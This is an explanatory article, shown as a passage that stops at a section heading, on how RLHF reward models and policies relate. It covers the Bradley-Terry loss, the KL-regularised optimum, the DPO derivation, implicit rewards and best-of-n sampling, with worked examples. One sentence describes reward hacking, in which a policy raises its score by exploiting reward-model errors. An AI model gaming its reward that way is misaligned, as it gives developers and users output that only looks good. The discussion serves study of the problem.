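# Whether reward models and policy models are interchangeable in RLHF

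## What reward models and policies are, and what exchanging them would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which responses are better. It involves two models. A policy model, or policy, writes responses to prompts. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score meant to reflect its quality. Training then shifts the policy towards responses that score well.

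Both models are usually language models, often copies of the same one, and researchers have tried using each in place of the other. They have scored responses with a policy's own probabilities, generated text with reward models, used one model both to answer and to judge answers, and dropped the separate reward model. Whether such an exchange works depends on its purpose and on some details of how developers build and train the two models.

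### The training pipeline

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating. Pretraining on web text makes a model good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling deadline and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

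The standard recipe for that further training comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 to imitate good responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, each between a preferred and a rejected response.

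The reward model was trained on those pairs. In the last stage, policy optimisation, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Contractors preferred the largest resulting model's outputs 85% of the time over those of the original GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters.

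The reward model in this recipe learns from noisy data, since the contractors who supplied it agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of contractors and held out a fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. A high score therefore means that these contractors would probably have liked the response, which doesn't guarantee that it is good.

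Developers seldom run the stages only once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the test prompts. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that now also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the answer, such as whether a mathematical result is correct. Learned reward models are still used for qualities that no such check can measure.

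### The two training objectives

Reward model training rests on a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the strengths. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score that can take any value, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, this gives

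$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\succ$ means "preferred to", $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded human choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

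$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of compared responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Before averaging, a pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the model ranks it correctly by one point, and 1.31 if the model ranks it wrongly by one point.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. The absolute level of a score has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

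Policy optimisation has a different objective. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The policy should then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

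The first term is the average score of responses that the policy generates. The second is the KL penalty. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, though developers sometimes use the pretrained base model, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy. A response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model counts as about 2.3 in that average. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model and a small one lets it move further to increase reward.

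According to *Back to Basics* (2024), the policy's text loses coherence without the penalty. The likely cause is that the reward model was trained on only a limited range of text. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that optimisation moves the policy's responses further from those in the training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. The policy can then raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors without improving, which is called reward hacking.

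The timing of the reward is another difficulty. Pan and colleagues describe writing as a series of decisions in which the policy chooses each token based on the prompt and the tokens so far, and receives a reward for the whole response only after the last token. To judge the earlier steps, some algorithms train a value model to predict the final reward from a partly written response. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value model with the reward model's weights.

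### One body and two output layers

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models and policies in a way that makes their resemblance clear. A language model has a large body, typically a transformer, which reads a sequence of tokens and produces a list of $D$ numbers, the hidden representation $\mathbf{h}$. An unembedding matrix $\mathbf{U}$ on top of the body has one row of $D$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $\mathbf{U}$ by $\mathbf{h}$ gives one number per token, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one.

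An explicit reward model keeps the body and replaces the matrix with a single list of $D$ weights, $\mathbf{u}$. Its score is the inner product of $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{h}$, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden representation of 4,000 numbers, the policy's output layer would have 400 million weights and the reward model's would have 4,000. The bodies can be identical at the start of training. The policy uses the hidden representation at every position because it has to produce a next token each time, while the explicit reward model normally uses the one at the final token, after the body has processed the whole response.

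*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard practice to give policies and reward models the same architecture, and often the same starting checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and the same data. Ouyang and colleagues made their reward model by removing the unembedding layer from a fine-tuned policy. The two models can differ in size, though. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training reward models at the larger size could be unstable.

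| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Weights during policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Prompt and the tokens so far | A probability for every possible next token | Change |
| Reference model | Prompt and the tokens so far | A probability for every possible next token | Frozen |
| Explicit reward model | Prompt and a finished response | One number | Frozen |
| Value model (only in some algorithms) | Prompt and a partly written response | The predicted final reward | Change |

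A policy can also give a finished response a single score, $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the response. A policy used this way is an implicit reward model. A generative judge also keeps the ordinary output layer, which it uses to write its verdict in words. Using an explicit reward model as a policy is more awkward because it doesn't output probabilities for the next token. Generating text with one requires searching through candidate texts.

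### Best-of-n sampling and the generation-verification gap

The simplest search of that kind, best-of-n sampling, still needs a policy to write the responses. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This changes no weights, but it requires generating and scoring $n$ responses for every one returned. The method can also test reward models. Swamy and colleagues used several reward models to choose among responses from a given policy and measured how often the chosen responses won against a baseline.

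Best-of-n sampling helps when a model can recognise a good response more reliably than it can produce one. The difference in difficulty between the two tasks is called the generation-verification gap. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route only requires following it from point to point, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one.

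For ordinary writing, it is harder to establish that judging is easier than generating, because no procedure settles whether a summary is good. Swamy and colleagues offer indirect evidence from summarisation experiments. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose between summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, and larger ones brought no clear improvement. They interpret this as a sign that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Model size is a rough measure of difficulty, but the interpretation is plausible. It matters for exchanging the two roles because a set of comparisons might be enough to train a good reward model but too small to train a good policy, even when both start from the same weights.

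### Four meanings of "interchangeable"

People who call reward models and policies interchangeable may be making any of four claims.

1. One can compute each function from the other. The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and the same formula read backwards turns a policy into a reward.
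2. One set of weights can do both jobs. An implicit reward model can also write responses, as Razin and colleagues note, because it is still a language model.
3. One can replace the other as a scorer or generator without loss of accuracy. Razin and colleagues tested this on statements of agreement and disagreement: when they reworded the responses, explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while implicit ones fell from perfect accuracy to about 2%.
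4. A pipeline that drops one of them ends with an equally good policy. Swamy and colleagues compared direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on compared responses with no separate reward model, with a version that used a reward model to label fresh responses from the policy, and the version with the reward model produced better summaries from the same human data.

Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the others, as Razin and colleagues showed in an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on pairs in which one response was a valid cycle and the other was not. Used as an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly better than the 98.0% of an explicit reward model built on the same language model. When the researchers used the same weights to generate cycles, none were correct. The conversion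 formula held and one set of weights could both score and write, but scoring accurately did not make the model able to generate valid cycles.

This can happen because an implicit reward measures how much more probable a response has become relative to the reference model. If training raises the probability of a correct cycle from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, its score rises by 2.3 times $\beta$. That can be enough to rank it above an incorrect one, even though the model will still almost never write it.

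Mathematical equivalence also does not settle which pipeline to use. Swamy and colleagues prove that training through a reward model and training the policy directly lead to the same policy, provided the two model classes can express the same reward functions and optimisation is exact. In experiments designed to stay close to those conditions, they still found a difference in summary quality. Either the conditions fail in some way that matters, or training in practice does not reach the optimum the proof describes.

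A negative answer to one version of the question does not settle the others either. A policy trained without a reward model may write answers that people like even if it judges other models' responses poorly. Developers may need two separate models during training but only one afterwards, since they often deploy only the policy.

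## How a reward determines a policy, and a policy a reward

Converting between rewards and policies uses the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. Deriving that solution takes a few lines of algebra and shows what the conversion assumes. The solution appears in earlier work, including *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues later used it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to derive the method of the same name (DPO).

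### The optimum of the KL-regularised objective

Take a single prompt $x$ and a fixed reward $r(x,y)$, and let $q(y)$ be any probability distribution over responses. If the policy may be any distribution at all, its behaviour on one prompt places no limit on its behaviour on another, so each prompt is a separate problem. The objective for this prompt is

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

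Writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ and taking out a factor of $-\beta$ merges the two sums:

$$J(q) = -\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence (times $-\beta$) if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't generally sum to one. Their sum is the partition function,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

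and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The old denominator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$. Substituting that and separating out the constant $\log Z(x)$ leaves

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Only the second term depends on $q$. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at $q=\pi^*$, where its value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

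The effect of the reward is easiest to see by comparing two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

If one response's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all of the policy's probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

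The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, and $Z(x)$ makes the result sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that this holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking that an answer is correct.

### Reading the formula backwards

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

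$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward. One can compute it by running the policy and the reference model over the response and adding up the log-probabilities each assigns to its tokens. The second term can't be computed in practice for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible responses of just 20 tokens. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

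### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. Then

$$Z = 0.7\,e^0 + 0.2\,e^1 + 0.1\,e^2 \approx 0.700 + 0.544 + 0.739 \approx 1.98, \qquad \log Z \approx 0.684.$$

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference | Same, plus log Z |
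|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.353 | −0.684 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.274 | 0.316 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.373 | 1.316 | 2 |

The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.02 and a KL penalty of 0.34, so its objective is 0.68, which equals $\log Z$. The reference policy has no penalty, but its average reward is only 0.4, so its objective is also 0.4. A policy that always wrote C would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, giving an objective of −0.30, which is worse than with no training.

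The log-ratios in the fifth column differ from the true rewards by the same amount, 0.684, in every row, so they rank the responses correctly and recover the one-point gaps between them.

The policy's raw probabilities rank the responses C, A, B, even though B has a higher reward than A. The reference model made A 3.5 times as probable as B, and B's one-point reward lead multiplies its odds against A by only 2.7, so A remains more probable. A policy's probability for a response depends on both the response's reward and its probability under the reference model, and dividing by the reference probability removes the second factor.

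Raw probabilities would work for a different kind of policy, which *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines as having probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, with no reference model. In the example, these would be 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. B would then have 73% of the combined probability of A and B, which is exactly the rate at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people prefer B to A. The general formula gives this policy when $\beta = 1$ and the reference model assigns every response the same probability, which no real language model does.

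### How DPO uses the inverse

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Substituting the inverse formula into that difference cancels the partition function:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

This expresses human preferences through the optimal policy, with no reward model in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues then replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and look for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The result is the DPO loss:

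$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The DPO loss is the standard reward-model loss with the policy's log-ratio to the reference model in place of the score $r_\phi$. Each training pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and the policy doesn't have to generate any text. Fitting this implicit reward model also produces the policy that is optimal for it, since the two share the same weights.

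Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for the implicit reward of the policy in training. The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each step pushes the policy towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The push is strongest when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. In the three-response example, people choose B over A in 73% of comparisons. Training starts with both log-ratios at zero, so every comparison has a weight of 0.5 and the majority preference moves the policy towards B. Once B's implicit reward is one point higher than A's, each choice of B has a weight of 0.27 and each choice of A has a weight of 0.73. Multiplying each weight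 by how often that choice occurs gives 0.73 × 0.27 in both directions, so the pushes cancel and training settles at the correct gap.

Without such a weight, the policy can lower the probability of rejected responses indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried a method that simply raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, and on summarisation prompts it produced long runs of the word "when".

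### Equivalence classes of rewards

DPO restricts rewards to the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward people could have, some reward of this form predicts the same comparisons.

Two rewards are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because $f(x)$ cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ multiplies both $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and the normalizer $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when one is divided by the other.

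The theorem assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Every equivalence class then contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives this reward. The result is still in the class because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and it equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ by the inverse formula.

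Each class contains only one log-ratio reward. If two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ give log-ratio rewards in the same class, differing by $f(x)$, then $\pi'(y\mid x) = \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response $y$. Summing over all responses gives $1 = e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so $f(x)=0$ and the rewards are identical.

In the example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (5, 6, 7) belong to the same class, and its log-ratio member is (−0.684, 0.316, 1.316). The condition that picks it out is

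$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = 1,$$

which just requires the policy's probabilities to sum to one. A consequence is that an implicit reward can't be positive for every response to a prompt, or negative for every response. If the policy has moved at all, some responses have gained probability and others have lost it. A positive score can therefore belong to a poor response if the alternatives are worse.

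### What the mapping presupposes

The reward offset between prompts can't be recovered from the policy. If all three responses to one prompt are excellent and all three responses to another are useless, the reward gaps within each set can still be the same. When the reference probabilities also match, the two prompts can have identical optimal policies, and the policy's log-ratios can't show which prompt received the better responses. An explicit reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts has the same problem, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Implicit rewards can rank responses to the same prompt, but the mathematics doesn't justify comparing scores across prompts.

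Recovering the reward also requires the reference model used in training. Using a different model $\pi'$ in its place gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}.$$

The last term is an error that varies from response to response, so it can change the ranking. Scoring by raw probability is the special case in which $\pi'$ assigns all responses the same probability.

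A wrong $\beta$ does less damage, because it scales every reward gap by the same factor and preserves the order. Reading the example's policy with $\beta = 2$ would double the one-point gap between A and B and raise the predicted preference for B from 73% to 88%. We can't recover the right value from the policy alone because, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) observes, multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with $\beta = 10$ would have produced the same policy as in the table.

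The support condition, that the reference model gives every response some probability, holds in theory for language models because the softmax function never outputs exactly zero. In practice, a tiny probability can be as bad as none. Multiplying a response's odds by $10^{20}$ takes a reward lead of about $46\beta$, which is 4.6 points at Rafailov and colleagues' default of $\beta = 0.1$. The exact optimum could therefore make a very unlikely response common. But a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the policy's own samples would almost never generate that response, so it would not learn its reward.

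The formula also applies only to a policy that has reached the optimum. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, widely used algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) optimise substitutes that only approximate the KL-regularised objective. Getting close to the maximum objective value isn't enough to recover the reward. If training in the example stopped at probabilities of 0.55, 0.13 and 0.32, the policy's objective value would be 0.59, about two thirds of the way from the reference policy's 0.40 to the maximum of 0.68. Yet its log-ratios would be −0.24, −0.43 and 1.16, which wrongly put A above B.

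The formula treats a response as one choice with one reward. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that in token-level or step-level versions, the log-ratio does not give the exact reward when the environment responds to the model's actions partly at random.

#### Limited model classes

The most demanding assumption is that the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real language model has far fewer weights than possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites cases in which a simple pass-or-fail check defines a target distribution that no standard token-by-token model can match. The best policy that training can reach may then differ greatly from the one in the formula.

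*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Three responses $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $1$. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally probable. Raising the probability of $a_1$ relative to $a_3$ necessarily lowers the probability of $a_2$, the best response.

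Suppose that nearly all the recorded comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$. People usually prefer $a_1$, so DPO increases $\theta$ to fit their choices. With $\beta = 10$, the best fit is $\theta \approx 0.1$, which gives probabilities of 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The best response, $a_2$, is now the least probable, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to about 1.97. The loss is small, but training has made the policy worse despite unlimited data, error-free optimisation and a reference model that covers every response. If most comparisons had been between $a_1$ and $a_2$, DPO would have moved $\theta$ in the right direction.

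The conversion from policy to reward also fails in this example, whichever method trains the policy. For every value of $\theta$, the log-ratio of $a_3$ is halfway between those of $a_1$ and $a_2$. But $a_3$ is last in the true order, so no policy in this class has log-ratios that rank all three correctly, including the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective within the class.

Restricted policy classes also lose more information about the reward than just the offset. Gopalan and colleagues show that, when $\beta$ is large, rewards that differ by more than an offset can lead to the same optimal policy. Here, changing the reward of $a_3$ hardly moves the optimum, because the first small step in $\theta$ moves probability between $a_1$ and $a_2$ and leaves the probability of $a_3$ almost unchanged.

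It is less certain how much this matters for large models. Gopalan and colleagues modified DPO by adding an adjustable number to each response's score, with constraints that make these numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 39.3% with the modified method, 27.1% with ordinary DPO and 25.4% before training. This fits their explanation, but the extra numbers also make the loss more flexible and might help for other reasons.

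### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The inverse formula works for any policy that gives every response a positive probability, including one that has never been near a human preference. Take such a policy $\pi$ and define a reward $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Its partition function is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 1,$$

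so the optimal policy for $\hat r$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is $\pi$ itself. A policy that insults every user is optimal for a reward that favours insults. Calling a language model a reward model in this sense therefore implies nothing about whether its reward is any good.

The policy is optimal for its implicit reward at every step of DPO training, including the first, when the reward is zero everywhere. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that the implicit reward changes whenever the policy's weights change, so the identity doesn't mean that the policy is maximising a fixed outside reward. Any connection between the implicit reward and what people want has to come from the preference comparisons.

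Different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose that the data in the three-response example contain only comparisons of A with B. The optimal policy fits them perfectly, but so does a policy with probabilities of 0.056, 0.044 and 0.900 for A, B and C, because its log-ratios also put B one point above A. This second policy's implicit reward puts C 4.7 points above A, when the true gap is two. The DPO loss is identical for both policies, so which one training produces depends on the starting point, the model and the optimiser.

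Zhao also points out that a preference label doesn't record the reasons behind a choice. If a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat, the label doesn't show how much they valued caution or brevity, or how they would judge two longer answers. An explicit reward model also has to extrapolate to such cases.

Even complete data can produce a reward that matches no rater's preferences. Swamy and colleagues caution that the Bradley-Terry assumption is not reasonable when a dataset pools the choices of many raters. If 60% of raters always prefer one response and 40% always prefer the other, the best-fitting reward puts the majority's choice 0.41 points ahead. That gap implies that all raters share the same weak, unreliable preference, when in fact each has a firm one. The policy computed from this reward would still be optimal for it.

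### A policy optimised against its own implicit reward

If a policy is also a reward model, one might hope to improve it by training it against its own scores. With the same $\beta$ and the same reference model, this changes nothing. Freeze the policy's implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and let $q$ be any candidate for the new policy. The objective is

$$J(q) = \beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

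The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(q) = -\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y\mid x)} = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $q=\pi$. The policy is therefore a fixed point, so optimising it against its own implicit reward returns the same policy. This holds even when the model class is not expressive, because the class always contains the policy being trained. It also holds without averaging over many samples. At $q=\pi$, the implicit reward of each response exactly equals its KL penalty, so even a single sampled response gives no reason to change the policy.

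Changing the penalty does change the policy. In the three-response example, halving $\beta$ in the KL penalty while keeping the implicit reward fixed shifts the optimum from (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) to (0.092, 0.193, 0.715). Keeping $\beta$ fixed and using the trained policy as the new reference model gives the same probabilities. Without a KL penalty, the optimum is to write C every time. Each change strengthens the preferences the policy already had, and would strengthen mistaken ones just as readily, because the reward contains no judgement from outside the policy.

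## Generating text with a reward model

The closed-form optimum gives the policy that a reward determines, but it doesn't provide a way to generate text from that policy. An explicit reward model returns one number for a finished response, whereas generating text requires a probability for every possible next token.

Sampling directly from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ requires $Z(x)$, a sum too large to compute, and generating one token at a time requires similar sums. The next token's probability is the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the text so far. As Rashid, Wu and colleagues note in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024), the number of terms in both totals grows exponentially with length. Practical methods therefore generate candidate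 text with a policy and use the reward model either to select among the candidates or to retrain the policy.

### Choosing among finished responses

The outputs of best-of-n sampling follow a different distribution from the reference model's, so the method defines a policy of its own. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its formula. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one response drawn from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, then

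$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

This is the chance that all $n$ draws score at most as high as $y$, minus the chance that they all score lower than $y$. In the earlier example, best-of-4 gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.240, 0.416 and 0.344. The average reward rises from 0.4 to 1.10, with a KL divergence of 0.47 from the reference model. The best possible policy at that divergence would average only slightly more, 1.15.

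When there are very many responses, each with a tiny probability, the divergence follows a simple formula. Rank the responses by reward and let $u$ be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses, for which $\log u$ averages $-1/n$. This gives

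$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence is about 1.84 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) at $n=16$ and 4.55 nats at $n=256$, so sixteen times the computation gives about two and a half times the divergence.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. If the reference model chooses between two equally likely responses, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, which is its value when best-of-n writes the better response every time, but the formula keeps growing with $n$. The formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. For $n=16$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005.

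Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as probable, although it makes a response with a median score 2,048 times less probable. If the reference model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, it takes about 693,000 samples to have an even chance of finding one. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes sampling methods' dependence on the base model's candidates as a fundamental limitation. Its method uses the reward model's gradients to insert tokens at a few positions and push the text towards a higher score.

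*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) describes rejection sampling as another way to select responses. The policy keeps generating responses until one reaches a chosen score. Easy prompts need few samples, but the search can be very long if the policy rarely reaches that score.

### Resampling by exponentiated reward

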